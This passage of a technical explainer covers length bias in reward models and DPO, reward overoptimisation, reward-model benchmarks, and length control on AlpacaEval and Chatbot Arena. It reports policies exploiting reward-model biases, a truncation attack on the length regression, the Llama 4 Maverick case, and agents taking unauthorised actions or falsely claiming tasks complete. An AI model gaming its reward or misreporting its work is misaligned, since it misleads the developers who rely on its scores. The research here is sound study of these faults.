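On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to barely above chance. Always choosing the longer answer is right 55.7% of the time on this dataset, so a reward model that stops using length loses some accuracy whatever else it has learned. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model had learned little except length. Balancing also discards data. Augmentation halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy, even though the added pairs were not designed to target length.

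With one exception, the policies trained on these reward models still wrote longer answers than at the start. After training with the balanced Stack data, answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203, and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. That win is more convincing because the shorter answers won under an evaluator that favours length. The drop in length also fits the derivation, since this reward model had a slightly negative correlation with length. On RLCD, where balancing left the correlation at 0.62, answers grew from 59 tokens to 82.

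### How reward models learn to favour length

RLCD shows that a balanced dataset can still produce a biased reward model. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for several passes over the data and tracked each pair's margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

Most margins stayed close to zero, so the reward models learned little from most pairs. The longer answer had usually been preferred in pairs with large positive margins, and the shorter answer in pairs with large negative margins, where the reward model was confidently wrong. The researchers explain that length is an easy pattern to learn from a few clear examples, and that the reward model then applies it to every pair, including those where it fails. Subtler qualities, such as whether an explanation is correct, vary too much from pair to pair to be learned as easily.

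A few easy pairs are evidently not the whole explanation for the pattern, at least for WebGPT. Training on only the low-confidence half of the data, which removes the easy pairs, lowered Stack's correlation from 0.55 to 0.31, but WebGPT's only from 0.72 to 0.67, so WebGPT's remaining pairs were enough to produce the same preference. Training on this half also lowered accuracy on all three datasets.

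A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than the one with 7 billion, but that is a small increase in size, and current reward models need to be tested separately. The direction of the length bias also depends on what raters are looking for. Short refusals are usually harmless, and when the researchers trained a reward model to recognise harmless answers, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO did not make answers longer.

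### Reward overoptimisation

Longer answers can raise both the reward model's score and true quality for a while. Reward overoptimisation begins when that proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls.

The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people, as the "gold" standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the gold model's score for the policies' answers rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

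They described the gold score as a function of $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's divergence from where it started:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns there at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

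A small extension of the worked example shows how length can produce such a curve. Suppose that $x$ extra tokens change an answer's true quality by $0.004x - 0.00004x^2$, so detail helps at first but eventually makes the answer worse. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy adds an average of 50 tokens and quality rises by 0.1, or 0.002 per token, which matches the reward model's rate. With $\beta = 0.05$, it adds 100 tokens and quality returns to its starting level. With $\beta = 0.025$, it adds 200 tokens and quality falls by 0.8, even though the reward model's score for length doubles each time $\beta$ is halved. Because the shift in length is proportional to $d$ in the normal model, true quality here follows the same formula as best-of-N.

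Gao and colleagues use length as an example. A reward model trained only on data in which longer answers are better may keep rewarding length beyond the range where that holds. They also mention seeing optimised policies give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

In their experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, while a larger policy made little difference. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn this could depend on the training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats their work as the closest precedent for measuring the effect.

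Replacing people with a gold reward model hides part of the length problem. If the gold model gives padded answers higher scores, the experiment counts padding as an improvement. The experiment measures how far a policy departs from what the labels reward, so it cannot detect a mistake in the labels.

Answers can also get much longer before overoptimisation begins. On WebGPT, the PPO policies of Singhal and colleagues gave answers more than twice as long as those of their starting policies. The extra words wasted readers' time, but the evaluator still judged the longer answers better overall.

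### Longer answers without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but answers still get longer. On the three datasets above, Singhal and colleagues found that DPO raised average answer length from 100 tokens to 164, from 203 to 248, and from 59 to 68. Each increase was smaller than PPO's.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) give the fullest early evidence in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences, one for replies in conversations with an assistant and one for summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, while chosen summaries averaged 37.9 and rejected ones 35.2. After DPO, the policy's answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ produced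 longer answers, as in the derivation. On the conversations, most of the growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate also peaked in that first tenth, while length continued to rise.

A gap of three or four tokens can grow this much partly because the DPO loss compares only the probabilities of the two answers in each pair and does not directly constrain the probability of any other answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with anything. The loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely, so a policy that splits its probability evenly between them minimises it, but so does one that always gives the third.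 In a real model, which unseen answers gain probability depends on how the network generalises, and greater length is an easy pattern to extend.

Park and colleagues tested whether the policy's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, correlates with answer length. It had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but on the policy's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of its variation. They conclude that the length bias appears mainly outside the training data, much as an ordinary reward model can fail on answers unlike those it has seen.

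Some of that correlation may come from how the implicit reward is calculated. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and when the policy generates the answer itself, each token adds a positive amount to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on average. Longer answers would therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if the policy were not biased toward length. This makes the 30% to 46% weaker evidence of why the answers doubled in length, though it does not explain the doubling itself.

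Summing over tokens may also bias training, since a longer answer contributes more terms to the loss. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the mathematics of DPO makes it sensitive to length, apart from any preference in the data. A modified loss that reduces this sensitivity produced answers 10% to 40% shorter and outperformed the methods it was compared with.

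DPO can overoptimise as well. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, with DPO and two similar methods. As they allowed the policy to move further from the reference policy, its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, typically rose and then fell. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, which is a reason for caution in applying any of these results to today's much larger models. It also explained more when the policy had to stay close to the reference policy. A tight KL limit makes the policy change less, but a larger share of that change may go into length.

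Adding a length penalty to the DPO loss did not prevent the eventual fall in win rate, and may have made it worse. These policies were evidently exploiting other features as well as length.

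## Testing a reward model for length bias

Before training a policy on a reward model, developers can test it for length bias by having it score existing answers of different lengths. This takes much less compute than a training run, but the common tests can give contradictory results. AllenAI-Llama-8B, a reward model from 2025, seems to favour long answers on one test, but on another it scores them so low that it often prefers a wrong answer.

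### Picking the longest answer

The simplest test is to count how often a reward model picks the longer answer. *PIKA* (2025) reports a version of this test with 5,000 prompts and five answers to each. The reward model preferred the longest answer for 30.8% of the prompts, and its preferred answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the main influence on the scores.

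Choosing at random would pick the longest of five answers 20% of the time, so that is the baseline for counting how often a reward model scores the longest answer highest. The count can't show whether that answer scored highest because of its length or its quality, and it doesn't measure the strength of a preference. A reward model that always scores the longer of two otherwise equal answers 0.01 points higher picks the longer answer as often as one that scores it five points higher.

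### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A correlation also uses the size of the differences in length and reward. Researchers calculate it in two ways. For the pooled correlation, they correlate reward with length across the answers to all prompts. In *PIKA*, the pooled correlation was 0.31. For the within-prompt correlation, they correlate reward with length separately for each prompt's answers, then average the results over prompts.

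These can differ completely. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to the question about tiles and three to a request to explain how vaccines work:

| Prompt | Shortest answer | Middle answer | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning tiles | 30 words, score 2 | 60 words, score 3 | 90 words, score 4 |
| How vaccines work | 110 words, score 1 | 140 words, score 2 | 170 words, score 3 |

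For each prompt, every 30 extra words add one point, so the within-prompt correlation is 1. But the vaccine answers are 80 words longer on average and score one point lower, which exactly offsets the pattern within each prompt. The pooled correlation is zero. In general,

$$\text{Cov}(r, L) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}(r, L \mid x)\big] + \text{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[L \mid x]\big)$$

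The first term on the right is the average covariance within a prompt, which is 20 here. The last term is the covariance between the prompts' average scores and their average lengths, which is −20 here.

Best-of-N would return the longest answer to each question, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) notes that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves these comparisons unchanged. Scoring every vaccine answer three points higher would raise the pooled correlation from zero to 0.99, and scoring them three points lower would reduce it to −0.59, but best-of-N would return the same two answers in both cases.

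Such a shift doesn't affect training either, since the best policy under RLHF depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group's mean reward, and PPO's value network can learn to predict it.

Lamparth and colleagues point out that the preference data do not determine the shift either. So two reward models could fit the same comparisons equally well but have very different pooled correlations. But the pooled correlation matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the highest-scoring tenth of a large collection of answers.

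The same distinction applies to tests of quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which four answers to one prompt have a true quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge scores all four equally, best-of-4 selection is random and yields an average quality of 0.74. The judge's scores could still correlate well with quality over a whole dataset if it gives higher scores to answers to easy prompts.

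Fein and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in real reward models. They generated 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and applied an existing correction that removes the overall relationship between reward and length. Across five reward models, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation was now negative for four of the five models. A developer who checked only the pooled correlation would have concluded that the correction worked.

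A within-prompt correlation isn't enough to predict how much longer answers will get, because the growth in length, approximated earlier as $\text{Cov}(L, r)/\beta$, also depends on how widely the scores vary. This spread differs a lot between reward models. On the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the average gap between chosen and rejected answers was 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B. If the spread of their scores for a single prompt differs in the same proportion, the same correlation would produce nearly four times as much growth with Skywork-Qwen-8B at the same $\beta$. GRPO removes much of this difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

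Nor can the within-prompt correlation separate length from what the extra words contain.

### Rewriting answers to change their length

A more direct test is to rewrite an answer to change its length, keeping the content as constant as possible, and check whether the reward model's choices change. Fein and colleagues ran this test on five reward models using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

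Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, attempted each problem 100 times. The researchers checked the solutions and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then asked the same model to rewrite each correct solution with more explanation and context, making it at least two to three times as long without changing the final answer. These verbose versions averaged 477 words.

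The test measures how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length has no effect, the rate should be the same for concise and verbose correct solutions. The table also gives each model's within-prompt correlation on ordinary GSM8K solutions and its pooled correlation on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Prefers correct solution when concise | Prefers correct solution when verbose | Within-prompt correlation | Pooled correlation |
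|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.297 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.024 | 0.465 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.005 | 0.296 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.030 | 0.369 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.022 | 0.267 |

The DeBERTa reward model, from 2023, is biased toward long solutions. It scored 83.7% in a comparison where the long solutions were the correct ones, but when solutions were similar in length, it did no better than chance at telling correct from incorrect. The 83.7% is therefore not evidence that extra explanation helped it follow the mathematics.

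The four newer models have the opposite bias. For at least a quarter of the problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the wrong solution below the concise correct one but above the verbose correct one. A small penalty for padding would be reasonable, since 300 unnecessary words don't help the reader. But a length penalty that outweighs correctness is too large, because a short wrong solution is no use to someone who needs the right answer.

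All four of these models have positive pooled correlations. A developer who relied on those figures would try to reduce the models' bias towards length, and might strengthen the reversed bias.

The within-prompt correlations are more accurate, but they are close to zero and so still don't reveal the reversed bias. They come from a small model's 64 ordinary attempts at each problem, which probably vary in length much less than an answer and a rewrite nearly three times as long. Other differences between the attempts could also hide a penalty. The reversed bias may have little effect at first on a policy whose answers resemble these attempts, but it would matter more if the policy began to explain its work at much greater length.

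Fein and colleagues suspect that the cause is training data that developers curated to stop reward models from favouring verbose answers. This is plausible because, if longer answers are better more often than not, a dataset in which they are preferred only half the time teaches a reward model to subtract points for length.

The history of the Skywork models gives this explanation some support. In 2024, an earlier Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured long, formatted answers. Its successor, Skywork-Llama-8B, uses the same base model but penalises verbose solutions. However, these results come from different tests, and the developers may have changed more than the data. The three newer Skywork models share a training method but lose between 7.5 and 13.9 points, so the base model seems to matter as well.

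AllenAI-Llama-8B has the largest reversal, but it fits the explanation less well. Malik and colleagues trained it on about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o and 80,000 pairs curated by Skywork. They say Skywork chose these pairs to produce high benchmark scores, which is a different aim from balancing length. Training the same reward model with and without the Skywork pairs would test the explanation directly.

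### RM-Bench and RewardBench 2

Developers can compare many reward models on the same answers using a benchmark such as *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether style can outweigh correctness. In one example, a reward model scores a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics then raises the wrong version's score to 4.66.

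RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. Each has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. For the general knowledge prompts, the right answers average 40 tokens in the concise style, 351 in detailed plain text and 423 with Markdown.

A reward model compares each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one, for nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers the three comparisons where the right answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" accuracy covers the three where the styles match, and "hard" accuracy covers the three where the wrong answer is more elaborate. A reward model that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy comparisons and 0% on hard ones.

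The top model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard mathematics comparisons it scored 28.4%, far worse than guessing. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the opposite pattern, with 57.5% on easy comparisons, 67.6% on normal ones and 69.4% on hard ones, so at least one model in 2024 already tended to score plainer answers higher. The gap between easy and hard accuracy shows that the two models lean in opposite directions, while their overall averages, 70.1% and 64.8%, do not.

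The hard score may predict what a policy will learn, but the evidence is limited. Liu and colleagues examined four policies trained with PPO on different reward models. The higher a reward model's hard accuracy on general questions, the less its policy's results depended on length and formatting.

RewardBench 2 is broader and does not deliberately vary length. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must score one acceptable answer above three unacceptable ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, relevance and whether an answer follows precise instructions.

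A smaller set uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if all the right answers score above the wrong ones, by a margin larger than the differences among the right answers. This discourages arbitrary preferences between equally good answers. The same scoring could test for length bias if the right answers differed only in length.

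Skywork-Llama-8B led RewardBench 2 in 2025 with 84.1%, and Fein and colleagues still list it as the leader in their 2026 paper. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored 72.8%. Both models prefer wrong solutions more often when the correct ones are verbose, so a good score on RewardBench 2 does not show that a reward model handles length well.

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between scores on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench across 17 reward models they had trained. This doesn't show that either benchmark would do, because the 17 included models trained on deliberately reversed preferences, and their very low scores on both benchmarks inflate the correlation. The comparison also uses RM-Bench's overall average, which hides the direction of any bias. The best of the 17 averaged 71.2% on RM-Bench, close to the top score from 2024.

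A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in best-of-N sampling better than in training. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of answers chosen by best-of-16. In PPO training, one reward model that scored only 49.8% on the benchmark produced a policy that averaged 60.2 on nine tasks, up from 54.1 before training. Another scored 72.9%, but its policy reached only 54.5, apparently because the researchers had built the reward model from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B than the one they used as the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that fixed test sets cannot certify that a correction has worked.

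### What else a rewrite changes

Rewriting an answer rarely changes only its length. Extra explanation can make a solution clearer or harder to follow, and each added sentence may introduce a mistake. In the GSM8K test, the verbose solutions had about 306 extra words, or roughly 15 sentences. If each sentence had a 1% chance of introducing an error, about 14% of the solutions would contain at least one new error, even if their final answers stayed correct.

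Some of the newer models' losses may come from verbose rewrites that made the explanation muddled or mistaken, and scoring those lower is not a bias against length. AllenAI-Llama-8B's 25-point loss would require many such rewrites, though. Scoring verbose versions of the wrong solutions would help show whether bad rewrites are the cause. If padding lowered their scores by a similar amount, new mistakes would be a less likely explanation, because those solutions were already wrong.

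Shortening an answer can remove useful information. RM-Bench's concise answers are summaries of its detailed ones, and a hard comparison on general knowledge can pair a correct answer of 40 tokens with a wrong one of nearly 500. Much of the long answer may be accurate and useful apart from its inserted error. Some of what RM-Bench counts as style bias could therefore be a preference for information that the summary left out.

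Rewriting also makes unrequested changes, which can create a false result. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the reward model penalized opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

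Their solution is to rewrite every answer twice and compare the two rewrites. To measure the effect of length on a long answer $y$, a researcher shortens it and then lengthens the shortened version:

$$\delta = r\big(x, \text{lengthen}(\text{shorten}(y))\big) - r\big(x, \text{shorten}(y)\big)$$

Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so habits such as correcting typos affect both and cancel out.

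On several leading reward models, this method gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers in a dataset. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Their findings are a good reason to distrust dataset-wide comparisons, which have much the same weakness as pooled correlations. But these findings do not account for the GSM8K results, because each verbose solution there was a rewrite of the concise one.

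Double rewriting works only if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is true of corrected typos, but not of many effects of changing length. Lengthening tends to add explanations and possible errors, while shortening tends to remove details. A second rewrite may not restore a detail that the first one dropped. If a rewriter cuts the warning about poisonous gas from the answer about tiles, the reward model should prefer a version that still has it. Someone has to read the pairs to find such cases.

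## Removing length from comparisons between models

Benchmarks such as RM-Bench test a reward model, but developers also need to know whether the policy trained on it gives better answers. They usually compare the policy's answers with another model's and count how often a person or an LLM judge prefers the policy's. If the judge favours longer answers, a correction that only removes padding lowers this win rate, and a developer who relies on it will abandon a correction that worked.

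Developers can estimate how much length affected a judge's verdicts and subtract that effect, even though they can't easily change the judge's preferences. Two well-known leaderboards, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, have used regression to make this adjustment.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions. The evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

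AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because people had shown biases similar to the judge's on the data the developers examined. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, other developers had a reason to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing the prompt was enough to do this. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with a prompt to be concise and 64.3% with a prompt to give as much detail as possible.

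Their correction starts with a formula for the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\!\Big(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term measures how good the evaluated model is overall. In the length term, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. Because $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is, and $\gamma_x$ is that difficulty.

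Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all the models together, then fit the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore leaves the existing scores unchanged. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the recomputed probabilities:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

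Suppose a correction to training has made a policy's answers shorter than the baseline's. The fitted model term is 0.2, $\phi$ is 0.6 and $s$ is 100 tokens. For two of the instructions, the calculation goes as follows:

| | First instruction | Second instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Length difference | −100 tokens | −200 tokens |
| Model term | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Length term | −0.46 | −0.58 |
| Instruction term | 0.50 | −0.50 |
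| Probability of winning | 56% | 29% |
| Probability with the length term at zero | 67% | 43% |

The policy's win rate over these two instructions is 43%, so it seems worse than the baseline, but its length-controlled win rate is 55%, so it seems better. A developer would keep the correction on the second figure and drop it on the first.

On the real leaderboard, the adjustment made win rates depend much less on whether models were asked to be brief or detailed. The table gives win rates in per cent.

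| Model and measure | Asked to be concise | Ordinary prompt | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, original | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

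The adjustment removed nearly all the variation for Mixtral but left a 12-point range for Claude 2.1. Some of that range may reflect real differences in quality, since asking for detail can make an answer more useful as well as longer.

Removing the effect of length also changed the rankings. A GPT-4 model from June 2023, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open Mistral model trained with DPO and sampled with best-of-16 fell eight places as its win rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which is consistent with the suspicion that some developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

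Dubois and colleagues checked the new ranking against Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest of any automatic benchmark they knew of in 2024. With so few models, the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena voters also favour longer answers to some extent, so agreement with them can't show that the adjustment removed the right amount of length bias. The higher correlation does suggest that AlpacaEval's judge had favoured length more than the voters did.

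### Style control on the Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The leaderboard applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, with one score per model instead of one per answer. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group then running the site, added terms for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

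Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' scores, and each $z_k$ measures how the answers differ in one feature. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) lists four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two values, $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, then normalised the result to make the coefficients comparable. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

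Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalisation divides by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. That is a modest preference, but many models were close together, so removing it changed their ranks:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
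|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had been level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but ended well below it after the adjustment. For Claude 3 Opus, controlling for formatting made more difference than controlling for length, even though the formatting coefficients are small. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so when the regression omits length, the formatting terms pick up part of its effect, and the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111. The votes alone can't fully separate the effect of length from that of formatting.

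The Arena, now a company named LMArena and later Arena, still uses style control. It uses Bradley-Terry partly because such terms are easy to add, according to its *FAQ* for 2026. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that style coefficients were fairly stable between April and July 2025. Scale AI also included style control in its rival leaderboard, according to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

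The same correction does not suit every kind of question. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that the company returned its search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two further biases in battles that begin inside an ordinary chat. Voters in those battles favoured the left-hand answer, and models had an advantage if a model from the same organisation had written the earlier turns.

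According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has also ranked models since July 2026 using reward models trained on millions of users' preferences. These rankings need the same tests for length bias as the reward models used to train language models.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, but it had entered a different version in the Arena. LMArena called that version "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and Meta's release text attributed a score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

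That score put the experimental version second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. With style control it came fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis. The public version was more concise, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that LMArena ranked the public version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

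The rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard had no warning that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. LMArena changed its policies in response.

Style control therefore corrected part of the problem, but fifth was still a high rank, possibly because the regression accounted for tokens, headers, bold text and lists but not for emojis or a cheerful tone. Arena soon added both. In its *Sentiment Control*, a language model classified the tone of each answer, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the new terms, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more plainly, rose.

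It is unclear how much of the experimental version's advantage came from length, because Meta's tuning changed several traits at once and some of that version's answers may have been better. But the case shows that a developer can still appeal to voters in other ways when a comparison controls for length.

Developers can also test many private versions and publish the one that scores best. Arena estimates that after 50 such tests and 3,000 votes, luck adds about 11 points to the winner's score, and that this gain fades as new votes arrive. But new votes would not remove an advantage that comes from style, because new voters are likely to share earlier voters' tastes.

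### Useful length and padding

Length adjustment assumes that the length term captures only a preference for length. LMSYS gives a case where it would also capture quality, since writing out the steps on a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and better.

The error can be large even if the judge has no length bias. Suppose a model matches the baseline's answers in length and quality on half the questions. On the other half, it gives answers like the 13-word one about tiles, which omits a warning the reader needs. The model wins 50% of the comparisons between matching answers and only 20% of the others, so its win rate is 35%, which accurately reflects the quality of its answers. But every shorter answer is also worse, so the regression can attribute the whole deficit to length. Setting the length term to zero then gives a win rate of 50%, as if the model had included the missing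 warnings.

The same adjustment takes credit away from a model that wins by including a warning the baseline forgot.

A developer could exploit this. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting answers won 3.7% of comparisons, but a simple version of the regression attributed their losses to length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. The published version penalises large values of $\phi$, so it attributes poor results to the model first. This lowered the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the original.

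One simpler adjustment calculates separate win rates for longer and shorter answers and then averages them, but the attack gained 40.8 points under it. Another simple adjustment divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It limited the gain to 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, but its correlation with the Arena was slightly lower, at 0.96.

The Arena's regression should resist this attack better, because all models share one length coefficient and a single developer has little influence on it. But sharing a coefficient means assuming that length matters equally to all users. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary analysis of Arena votes, found that users' tastes differ mainly over style, including verbosity. The average coefficient may remove too little credit for length when someone wants a quick answer about tiles,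 and too much when a student wants a full explanation.

The adjustment also becomes guesswork when two models rarely write answers of similar length. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) used a regression to compare the accuracy of small models that answer questions about images. DatologyAI's own model averaged about 30 tokens per answer and Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284, with almost the same accuracy (69.1% and 70.4%). Their length distributions overlapped by only 2.2%, so DatologyAI concluded that it could not match the pair for length. Much of Qwen's length was written reasoning, so a model that gave its answers in 30 tokens would have been working in a different way.

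### Confidence and omission

Suppose two models each answer the question about tiles in 31 words. One answer states that bleach will remove the mould, and the other adds that bleach may not reach mould inside the grout. Because the answers are equally long, the length term is zero and the adjustment has no effect. The result then depends on whether the judge values the caveat. Hosking and colleagues found that people often miss errors in assertive answers, so the more confident answer may well win even if it is wrong.

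A training method that shortens answers by removing expressions of uncertainty could raise the length-controlled win rate while making the model less trustworthy. The win rate also may not reflect a missing warning if the baseline omits it too or the judge doesn't detect that the reader needs it. Developers can't assume that a judge's general preference accounts for such faults. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

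These traits need their own measurements. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, separate from its vote-based rankings, which tracks how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or misrepresent a task as complete. A developer training a policy to be brief would at least need to check whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and whether warnings in the longer answers still appear in the shorter ones.

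## Correcting the reward model

Adjusting a leaderboard for length doesn't make the judge less biased. That may be good enough for ranking finished models, but a policy learns from the reward model's scores during training, so developers have to correct those scores. They can change the comparisons the reward model learns from, its structure, the scores it gives, or the internal activations behind those scores.

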